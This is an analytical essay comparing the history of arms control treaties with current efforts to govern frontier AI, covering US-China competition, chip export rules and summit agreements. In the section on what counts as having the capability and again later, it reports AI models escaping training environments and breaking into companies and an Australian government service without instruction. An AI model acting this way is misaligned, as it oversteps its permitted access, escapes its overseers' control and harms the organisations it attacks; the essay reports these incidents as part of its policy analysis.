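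No one knows whether Moscow would have agreed to ban MIRVs. Kissinger wrote that it ignored American hints, but his own delegation had orders not to explore the subject. William Hyland, one of his closest aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I, but doubted that Nixon could have persuaded both the Pentagon and the Soviets. Kieninger relies on American sources, which cannot show what the Soviet leaders would have accepted. They had rejected a freeze in 1964, when they were behind, and in 1970 they wanted to keep testing. A ban was perhaps less likely than not even in 1969, and by 1971 it was hardly possible.

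The harm from leaving MIRVs unlimited is clearer. In the same volume, the Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin conclude that limits on MIRVs around 1970 would have made the rivalry much less intense and dangerous. Some of the fear was probably exaggerated, and Pavel Podvig titled his later study of the Soviet build-up "The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't". But both governments paid for thousands of extra warheads, and each felt less safe as a result.

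The shifting-power argument predicts that a leader feels no urgency to negotiate limits until its lead is about to disappear, and the United States followed this pattern. In 1969 it could have offered to give up something the Soviet Union lacked, but by 1973 it had nothing comparable to trade.

### Germ weapons

The United States had an advanced biological weapons programme, with stocks and a production plant, when Nixon renounced the weapons in November 1969, so this case differs from those of the seabed and lasers. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) traced the policy review to several pressures, including accidents in testing and transport, the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and new proposals at the UN. Military reasons mattered too. Germs act slowly and unpredictably, and a country with nuclear weapons did not need them to deter anyone. They were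 also cheap, so accepting them would have helped poorer states most.

The United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons and then joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling them. Britain had proposed the treaty. It has no inspectors, and a member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

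The Soviet Union signed the treaty, then expanded its programme under the cover of civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts cheating of this kind when the chance of detection is low. It does not explain why Washington signed. Washington probably signed because it had already given up the weapons on its own, so the treaty did not require it to give up anything more.

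*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that major powers blocked a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001. The convention supports the claim that leading states set terms that favor them better than most early limits do, because those states gave up a weapon they could do without, while other countries gave up one of the few they could afford.

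### Bans without the leading states

Smaller states have sometimes gone ahead without waiting for the major powers. In 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa the next year and sign a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and stayed out when the other governments refused. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out.

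The campaign against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, copied this method. Talks under the conventional weapons convention need consensus, so any state can block a result. In 2007 a group of governments led by Norway began a separate process in Oslo. Wan and colleagues identify four differences:

- States committed themselves to the goal before they negotiated.
- They set a two-year deadline.
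- They could vote, so nobody had a veto.
- Campaigners took part alongside governments.

The treaty followed in 2008, and Wan and colleagues put its signatories at 111. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. Within weeks of the final text, the Pentagon promised to stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded after 2018, the clearest change in policy by a non-signatory. It dropped the deadline in 2017, and in 2023 the United States began sending older types to Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions openly in their war. Wan and colleagues believe the treaty damaged the reputations of users, which is plausible, but this did not stop governments that thought they needed the weapon.

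The nuclear prohibition treaty of 2017 had less effect on the states it was aimed at. It passed with 122 votes and took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons or NATO member has joined.

These treaties count against the claim that controls arrive because the leading states are ahead, since the leading powers opposed them. They also reverse the usual terms by placing the burden on states that were never ahead. A country with no dangerous neighbour can accept that burden, but the Baltic states, Poland and Finland left the landmine treaty after deciding that they faced a dangerous neighbour.

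### What the successful limits have in common

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count limits on blinding lasers, biological weapons, environmental warfare, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and bases in Antarctica or on the Moon among the early successes. They agree with Watts that weapons may be easier to ban before armed forces depend on them. But Watts and Rebecca Crootof, two legal scholars whose work CNAS compares, both treat military effectiveness as probably the most important factor, and the early limits fit that view at least as well. In each case the leading states doubted that the weapon was worth much, or had submarines, guided missiles or nuclear deterrence to do the job instead.

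Timing still mattered. The Pentagon dropped the rifle laser at fifty prototypes, before it had decided on full production, and seabed weapons had no budget. By contrast, MIRVs were the one new offensive programme Nixon had money for. Rules that people can state in a sentence also seem to last longer, and Lamberth and Scharre note that the laser ban forbids a purpose instead of setting technical limits.

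These early limits did not all come with good inspection. The bans on blinding lasers and germ weapons have no inspections, and the seabed treaty allows little more than observation. The leading states accepted this because they thought secret cheating would not change the balance of power much. The Soviet germ weapons programme severely tested that belief. The United States came through largely because it could fall back on nuclear weapons, which most members of the germ weapons ban did not have.

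The most important condition is that the leading states expect to lose little, but their forecasts were poor. In 1969 the Joint Chiefs opposed limits on both seabed weapons and MIRVs because the United States might need them. The United States never built the seabed weapons, and within a few years its officials were trying to negotiate away the Soviet MIRVs.

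## How strong is the pattern across the whole record?

Single cases can support almost any view of why controls come late, so it helps to line them up under one rule. The table below covers sixteen regimes. The first date is the year in which a leading military power first made the technology work, in a test or in war. The second is the year in which governments agreed on the rules or, for a group of exporters, began acting together. The other codes follow three rules:

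- The timing claim holds if the demonstration came first.
- The cause claim holds only if the leaders agreed because they were ahead, and not because something else had changed.
- The terms claim holds if the rules let the leaders keep or do something that they deny to others, or take away a weapon that weaker states needed more.

A question mark means the evidence is mixed. An asterisk marks the six cases that confirm the timing claim by definition, namely the limits among holders and the nonproliferation regimes.

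| Regime | First demonstrated | Agreed | Gap in years | Timing | Cause | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives dropped from the air | 1849 by balloon, 1911 by aeroplane | 1899 | 50 or −12 | ? | No | ? |
| Washington naval treaty* | 1906 | 1922 | 16 | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Geneva Protocol on gas | 1915 | 1925 | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Partial test ban | 1945 | 1963 | 18 | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Never | 1963 | None | No | No | No |
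| Non-Proliferation Treaty* | 1945 | 1968 | 23 | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Seabed Treaty | Never | 1971 | None | No | No | No |
| Missile defence (ABM Treaty)* | 1961 | 1972 | 11 | Yes | No | ? |
| SALT I limits on launchers* | 1957 | 1972 | 15 | Yes | No | ? |
| Biological Weapons Convention | By 1942 | 1972 | 30 or more | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group* | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | Yes | ? | Yes |
| Missile export regime* | 1942 | 1987 | 45 | Yes | ? | Yes |
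| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915 | 1992 | 77 | Yes | No | ? |
| Blinding lasers | 1991? | 1995 | 4? | ? | No | ? |
| Landmine convention | By 1945 | 1997 | 52 or more | Yes | No | No |
| Cluster munitions convention | By 1945 | 2008 | 63 or more | Yes | No | No |

Some of the disputed entries depend on definitions. Austria had dropped bombs from balloons on Venice in 1849, so the 1899 ban came after balloons had been used for bombing but before aeroplanes existed. The entry for blinding lasers is based on prototypes that no army had used in battle.

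| Claim | Holds | Fails | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing, all sixteen, by demonstration | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Timing, all sixteen, by deployment | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Timing, the ten without an asterisk, by demonstration | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Timing, the ten without an asterisk, by deployment | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Cause | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| Terms | 6 | 5 | 5 |

The choice of date matters most for the ten regimes that could have come early. If we count from deployment, four of the ten came before any army had fielded the weapon. These are the two clear exceptions and the bans on blinding lasers and on bombing from the air. The ABM Treaty becomes a disputed case, because the Soviet Union was still building its defences around Moscow. Of the twelve regimes that clearly came after a demonstration, half took more than 26 years to follow it.

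The cause claim has the weakest support, with no case that clearly fits it. In the five disputed cases, the leaders could write the rules only because they were ahead, but they acted because they might lose that position. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, reads Cold War arms control more generally as a way for the two superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. On that reading, SALT I and the ABM Treaty would also become disputed cases, but not clear successes, because the two governments were protecting a lead over everyone else while bargaining as rough equals.

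Another list gives a similar result. CNAS assigns a motive to each of 44 historical attempts at arms control, and only four have "retain political control". Three of those are old bans on crossbows and firearms, and the fourth is the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, which coordinates exports of conventional arms. The count probably understates how common this motive is, because the study lists the missile export regime under strategic stability but describes it in the text as a security cartel whose members want to keep a military advantage.

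### What the larger datasets record

Sixteen hand-picked regimes are a small sample. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University has built a larger database of arms control agreements, which Wan and colleagues used to sort 128 agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 by who checks compliance. At the top level, an independent body can verify what states say. At the second, states only report on themselves, and at the third, members can only raise concerns. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements.

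Wan and colleagues also counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START.

These figures come from a two-day research event in April 2026 and are less precise than they look. One heading describes 40 per cent of agreements as 40 per cent of "all regulated weapons", but one agreement can cover many weapons or none in particular. The SALT talks appear among the achievements of independent inspection, although SALT I relied on each side's own satellites. The zero for the 2000s is also odd, because the 2006 treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Central Asia requires its members to accept IAEA inspections. The decline after the 1990s is probably real, but the exact numbers might change with more careful coding.

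The size of the record depends on definitions. Vaynman's count includes about 225 agreements, nearly twice as many as Uppsala's, and covers a century more.

A proper test of the timing claim needs data on who held the capability when each treaty was signed, which none of the datasets appears to record. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes four linked datasets on agreements, the weapons and facilities they cover, the means of verification, and the links between agreements. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a study of how long agreements last, comes closest. It records whether at least one member has nuclear weapons, which doesn't indicate who had lasers or missiles.

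*Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) supplies the missing adoption data. It records which states adopted each of 31 military technologies but doesn't cover treaties. Someone could match it with treaty data, but adoption is closer to deployment than to demonstration, so controls would look slightly earlier relative to the technology than they were. The combined dataset would also need to include failed attempts at control. Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* is probably the best available starting point, because it lists every agreement proposed since 1945, with dates of signature and entry into force where they apply.

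Vaynman and Volpe include technologies that no agreement limits, which makes their 29 cases more useful than a list of treaties. But they count only weapons that armed forces used in service, so a weapon that an early ban kept out of every arsenal would be missing from their data unless it belonged to a broader category, as orbital bombs do. They also group mutual limits with export controls and with terms that victors imposed on the defeated, and they leave the effect of relative power to later research.

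### Treaties that ask for little

Better data would still leave a problem with counting. In the 1990s some legal scholars and political scientists pointed out that states mostly comply with their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people assumed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A board member who wants to cut music budgets attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears equally few mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestra that rehearses less may have chosen easier pieces.

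States choose treaties they can keep, much as orchestras choose music they can play. The important measure is therefore a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties make cheating more tempting and so need harsher punishment. In one worked example, both sides begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. If each agrees to cut them by 5 per cent, the threat of losing the other's cooperation for two periods is enough to stop both from cheating. Even if a single violation ended cooperation forever, the deepest cut that would hold is about 37 per cent.

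Some of the evidence comes from arms control. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides planned anyway. START cut warheads by about 40 per cent, but Downs and colleagues doubt that it was a much deeper agreement. Depth is usually measured against what a state was building before, which may be a poor guide here because the Soviet system that had built those arsenals was collapsing.

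The argument was about compliance, but it applies to timing too. If governments mostly sign treaties that require what they already intend to do, a treaty's date may show when the weapon stopped being worth much to the leading states. Congress ordered the destruction of most of the American chemical stockpile in 1985, seven years before the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaties on germ warfare, orbit and the seabed likewise banned weapons that the United States had already given up or was not building. The table counts each of these treaties the same as one that changed a government's plans.

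Leading states clearly gave up something they were paying for or about to buy in perhaps three of the sixteen cases: the Washington naval treaty, the ABM Treaty and the ban on blinding lasers. These agreements came about 16, 11 and 4 years after the technology was first demonstrated, all in the shorter half of the gaps. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but this is roughly what one would expect from Watts's finding about weapons already built into military operations.

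The shallow treaties still deserve some weight, because a treaty's depth varies between members and over time. Costa Rica gave up nothing by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while West Germany gave up a good deal. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit was easy to accept in 1967, but it would now constrain Russia if American reports of a Russian weapon are right.

### Which trigger fits best?

If the lead did not produce these regimes, something else did, and five candidates have come up repeatedly. The next table counts a regime under a trigger only where the fit is clear, and pairs each trigger with a case where the same condition was present but no effective regime followed.

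| Trigger | Regimes it clearly fits | Number | Present without an effective regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading power had the capability | All but orbit, seabed, lasers and bombing from the air | 12 | Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1963 |
| Rough parity among the main holders or likely holders | Washington, Geneva Protocol, orbit, Non-Proliferation Treaty, ABM, SALT I, chemical weapons | 7 | Multiple warheads, until 1991 |
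| Leaders could see violations with their own means | Bombing from the air, Washington, Geneva Protocol, partial test ban, ABM, SALT I | 6 | Hydrogen bomb tests, 1952 |
| Alarm at spread | Partial test ban, Non-Proliferation Treaty, Nuclear Suppliers Group, missile exports, lasers | 5 | Armed drones |
| A shock or crisis | Geneva Protocol, partial test ban, Non-Proliferation Treaty, Nuclear Suppliers Group | 4 | Hiroshima |

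Possession of the technology fits more regimes than any other explanation, but it explains their timing poorly because states usually have the technology for many years before a treaty. Possession may still be necessary for some kinds of rule.

Among the conditions that change, rough parity fits the record best. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), from the same Uppsala event, offers some support. It scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification, and treaties between Washington and Moscow score highest, with START I at about 59 and New START at 57. It attributes this to political symmetry, since both sides could demand the same inspections of each other. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran weakens this explanation a little, because it came fourth, with 49, although only Iran was under inspection. The scores also measure only how strict an agreement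 is once it exists, and they depend on weights that the team chose.

Rivals that agreed to limit their own forces were usually about level. When they limited other countries' forces instead, they were usually worried about newcomers acquiring the weapon. Together these two conditions cover eleven of the sixteen cases. In the other five, the leading states stayed out (landmines and cluster munitions), had little use for the weapon (seabed and biological weapons), or could not yet tell how useful it would be (aerial bombing). Two triggers seem to explain the record better than any single one, though a theory with two triggers and an exception for treaties that required little of the leading states would be hard to refute with any sixteen cases.

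Shocks are the hardest candidate to judge, because something alarming happens in most years and a shock is easy to find after the fact. A loose count could include the gas attacks of the 1980s as a shock behind the chemical convention, and the high-altitude nuclear test of 1962 as one behind the ban on weapons in orbit.

Ease of checking has the best evidence from outside the table, because Vaynman and Volpe's data include failures. In all 18 of their cases where observers could easily tell military from civilian versions, states reached some agreement or victors imposed one. Where observers could not, there was an agreement in only 4 of 11. But the 18 cases are not independent. For example, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe covers four of them (aircraft, helicopters, armoured vehicles and artillery). Proposed bans on hydrogen bomb tests and multiple-warhead tests also failed,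 even though they would have been easy to check. Ease of checking seems to make an agreement possible when governments already want one.

Sixteen regimes are too few to settle much more than this. Two of the ten that could have come early clearly did. If those ten were a random sample, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true share of early regimes would run from about 3 to 56 per cent, so early regimes could be very rare or slightly more common than not. Counting by deployment gives four early cases and an interval of 12 to 74 per cent. But the regimes are not a random sample. Eight of the sixteen date from 1963 to 1975, when the same two governments led and often sent the same officials, so they may be closer to one long negotiation than to eight separate tests. Recoding one doubtful entry, such as the superpowers' ability to see bombs in orbit, would make ease of checking fit the record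 as well as parity does.

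## Who leads in frontier AI, and what rules bind the leaders so far?

All sixteen regimes in the count covered technologies whose tests people could observe or at least imagine. Frontier AI has no equivalent of the first nuclear explosion. Every few months, one of the companies building it releases a slightly better model, and these companies also keep stronger models in-house that outsiders cannot measure. To judge whether AI rules come after the capability, we must therefore first decide which capability we mean.

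### What would it mean to have it?

So far, a state has counted as holding a capability once it has demonstrated it in a working test. The closest equivalent in AI is a benchmark score. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* reports a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is a little over four months of progress. A rule based on such a scale needs a cut-off, but no particular score marks a distinct change in capability.

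The American government owned the first atomic bombs, but it does not own these models and has only indirect power over them. It controls exports, and according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), it also reviews new models before release under an arrangement that is voluntary in name only. Any treaty would bind governments, which would then have to bind their companies.

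A model is also of limited use without the chips to run it. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, so any government can download a system close to the frontier. But the number of copies a government can run at once depends on how many chips it has. A country that can run a million copies has far more power than one that can run a thousand copies of the same model.

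Whether a rule comes late depends on what it limits. A rule against AI agents breaking into computer systems would be late, because they have already done so. According to the German Marshall Fund, a group of OpenAI models escaped their training environment in July 2026 and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month, and Google and the Chinese company Moonshot have had similar incidents. A rule against AI that designs its own successors without human supervision would still be preventive.

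The terms in use may blur this difference. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two presidents agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". If that term covers today's models, diplomats will need a different one for systems that nobody has built yet.

### How long is the lead?

The strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that since 2023 Chinese models had taken seven months on average to match the best American ones, with gaps of four to fourteen months. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the best open-weight model at the time was Chinese, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models were still some months behind the frontier.

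The same gap in months means a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. At 14 points a year, a seven-month gap is about eight points on Epoch's scale. If progress doubled in speed and China stayed seven months behind, the gap would grow to about sixteen points.

The American lead in compute looks larger. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the dataset and China had 15 per cent. The dataset covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide what they have. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but he was defending American policy at the time.

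Analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence think the United States and China are moving towards parity and that China could lead in developing large language models by 2030, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. They also expect the United States to keep its advantage in the most powerful base models, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast for 2030.

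The leader has a short lead in models and a longer one in chips. According to the shifting-power argument, a leader in roughly this position would want rules, while a rising rival would prefer to wait. The position also affects which rules the leader chooses, because chips are what it can withhold.

### The dispute over distillation

Part of the argument about the lead concerns copying. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The second developer pays for the questions and the training but skips much of the research that made the answers good. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

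On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports that the practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

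How much distillation matters is unsettled. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models, while two people familiar with Chinese development called it one factor among several. If the official is right, American companies partly control the size of their lead, and stricter checks on customers would widen it. Chinese models would also probably follow the frontier closely without passing it, because copying a model is a poor way to surpass it. If distillation is only one factor, Chinese companies are more likely to be making their own advances, and cutting off their access to American models would delay them less.

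Neither side has published evidence that would settle this. The intelligence agencies' accusation should be taken seriously, but the agencies serve a government that wants tighter controls. The nuclear record also gives some reason for doubt. Groves thought secrecy and control of uranium would keep the Soviet Union twenty years behind, but the gap was about four years.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

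Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University argued in their June 2025 AI Frontiers essay that nuclear nonproliferation is the wrong model for AI. One of their three arguments is the point about AI's continuous value mentioned earlier.

AI is a more general technology than nuclear technology. Weapons are the nuclear use that dominates international politics, and reactors supply less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has many uses, most of them commercial, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that it is not a weapon.

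Their second point is about excludability, their term for how far one party can keep others from getting something. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI's nearest equivalent is the advanced chip. They grant that the chip supply chain is narrow, since TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates design. But smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese firms have strong reason to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. On this view, export controls delay the spread of AI, and the useful question is how to use the delay. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for things everybody has, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

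The best reply to Horowitz and Kahn comes from Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms because large data centres are detectable and chips can be withheld and counted. Horowitz and Kahn also make uranium sound scarcer than it was. Prospectors had found plenty by the 1950s, and the difficulty of enriching it or making plutonium kept most countries from a bomb. That difficulty eased slowly as more countries learned the technique, which seems similar to what Horowitz and Kahn predict for chips.

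Limits on a technology whose value rises continuously work poorly, but they do work to some extent. The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of warships, even though they came in every size. The missile exporters likewise set limits on range and payload, which also vary continuously. Such thresholds encourage products designed to fall just below them. China's M-11 missile was just under the limit, and after the United States first restricted chip exports in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China to fit just under the new limits. Rules issued in 2023 covered those chips as well.

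The essay's doubts about whether AI adds much to dangerous skills look dated after the break-ins of 2026, when models attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the American chips they are allowed to buy, because they are building up their own supply, which is the kind of substitution Horowitz and Kahn predicted.

They are most persuasive about ordinary AI, which is already too widespread for anything like the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons than they think it is now. The missile export regime seems a better comparison than the treaty because it involves a few suppliers, a dual-use product, no inspectors, and controls that could delay others from catching up with the leaders.

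### What the leaders have agreed to

The first international summit on AI safety met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising serious risks from frontier models. At Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, and the New Delhi summit produced another voluntary declaration a year later. None of these texts binds any government.

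The only binding treaty on AI is a convention from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed immediately, though signatories are not bound until they ratify. China has not signed. The convention protects human rights and democracy from harmful uses of AI, but it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, including the training of frontier models.

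In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and it does not cover military AI. When the Assembly voted on the members in February 2026, the United States was one of only two countries opposed.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, November 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

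At the Washington summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two leading states agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Trump had written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" days before the summit, and few people expected more than this small step.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the alert channel, which incidents would count or what should follow an alert. Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but the Chinese summary did not mention them. The article illustrates the difficulty with an incident in June, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government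 health statistics service during a training exercise. It is not obvious that Washington would have to tell Beijing about that, and Australia is not on the channel.

After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. His descriptions ranged from human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes to "no major military operation" starting without a person involved. The narrower version would change little, since no government is known to have let a machine start a major operation, and it would permit a drone that chooses its own targets within one. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, notes that neither side has released a text or explained how anyone would enforce the agreement. Xinhua reported that Xi said AI must remain under human control,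 so the Chinese side has at least endorsed the principle.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more ground but is vaguer. Trump said the two countries would make "joint guardrails" because "there really is no third place", a reason either superpower could have given in 1967.

### One word in Geneva

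While Bessent was talking about human control, American diplomats in Geneva were helping to keep it out of a treaty. The 128 members of the convention on conventional weapons, which produced the ban on blinding lasers, held a review conference that ended on 21 November. The UN had been discussing autonomous weapons under that convention for more than ten years.

During the UN arms conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, counted 98 states in support of a legally binding instrument, though its count includes states that were only open to the idea (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group that wanted a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover such weapons, according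 to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The conference works by consensus, so the majority lost some text with each objection. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. The draft protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, under the draft text, states were still to "negotiate" this instrument, and the text still mentioned prohibitions. Russia objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

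An expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether to recommend making it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross, in ICRC (2026), regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The new mandate is a small step forward, because since 2023 the group's task had been only to formulate elements of an instrument. But Løvold, who openly supports a treaty, is right that either objector can still stop a binding text at the end. Meanwhile, armies are using AI to choose targets, and according to Watts's finding, each year of use makes a limit harder to achieve.

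### What the leaders have imposed on others

Rules on what other countries may buy have developed much faster. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The details change often, so they are easier to follow in a table.

| Date | What Washington did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Barred the best AI chips from China | Tighter |
| October–November 2023 | Lowered the limits and required licences for Chinese-owned firms anywhere | Tighter |
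| January 2025 | Announced a licensing system for most of the world | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce that system | Looser |
| January 2026 | Opened sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, to China | Looser |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese subsidiaries abroad still need licences | Tighter |
| November 2026 | Extended the rules to computing power rented from overseas data centres | Tighter |

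In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for sales of H200-class chips to China with case-by-case review. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and the seller must certify that American customers will not have to wait. China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as customers in the United States, who can also buy newer chips. The bureau says it acts on "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority", which is a plainer statement of the leader's aim than any treaty in the count of sixteen gave.

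Under the rule, a Chinese company could now apply for H200s in Shanghai with some hope of success, but the bureau would still presume denial if the company wanted the same chips in Malaysia. Some firms may have obtained chips without a licence. Quartz (2026) describes concern that Chinese companies had acquired Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that the licence requirement had been in force since 2023, regardless of what buyers had concluded from the May 2025 announcement. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* notes that the guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had.

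Chinese companies could still train models on rented chips in other countries, and the November rule addresses this. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify the end users, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also requires additional licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) mentions an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements, so an American firm may find it easier to build a data centre in Malaysia than a Malaysian firm does. Tang says the rule took effect immediately, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says it takes effect 90 days later.

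The allies also have a supply arrangement called Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 for cooperation on the minerals, chips and energy that AI needs. Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, told the Hudson Institute that "American-led systems" should become the global default. In mid-November 2026 members signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and illegal transfer. InternetUA lists Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates as America's partners. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) counts nine partners and reports that the declaration sets up five working groups but does not yet restrict any trade.

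NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* noted that India and Brazil were missing from the initiative's first group. Eleven months later India was a signatory, just as it had eventually joined the missile regime, and Brazil was on the list of countries that need extra licences for chips.

China can also restrict exports of goods whose supply it dominates. It did so with rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and the United States was still asking for normal shipments in September 2026.

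### Scoring the two groups

The table uses the same rules as the count of sixteen regimes. An asterisk again marks controls that confirm the timing claim by definition. The table omits the UN panel, the Geneva mandate, and the proposals company heads made in the autumn for pacing frontier development, because none of these limits anything yet.

| Rule | Timing | Cause | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Limits on the leaders* | | | |
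| Summit promises, including Seoul | ? | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | Yes | No | ? |
| Paris Call | Yes | No | No |
| Human control of major operations | No | No | No |
| *Controls on others* | | | |
| American chip rules* | Yes | ? | Yes |
| San Francisco Declaration* | Yes | ? | Yes |

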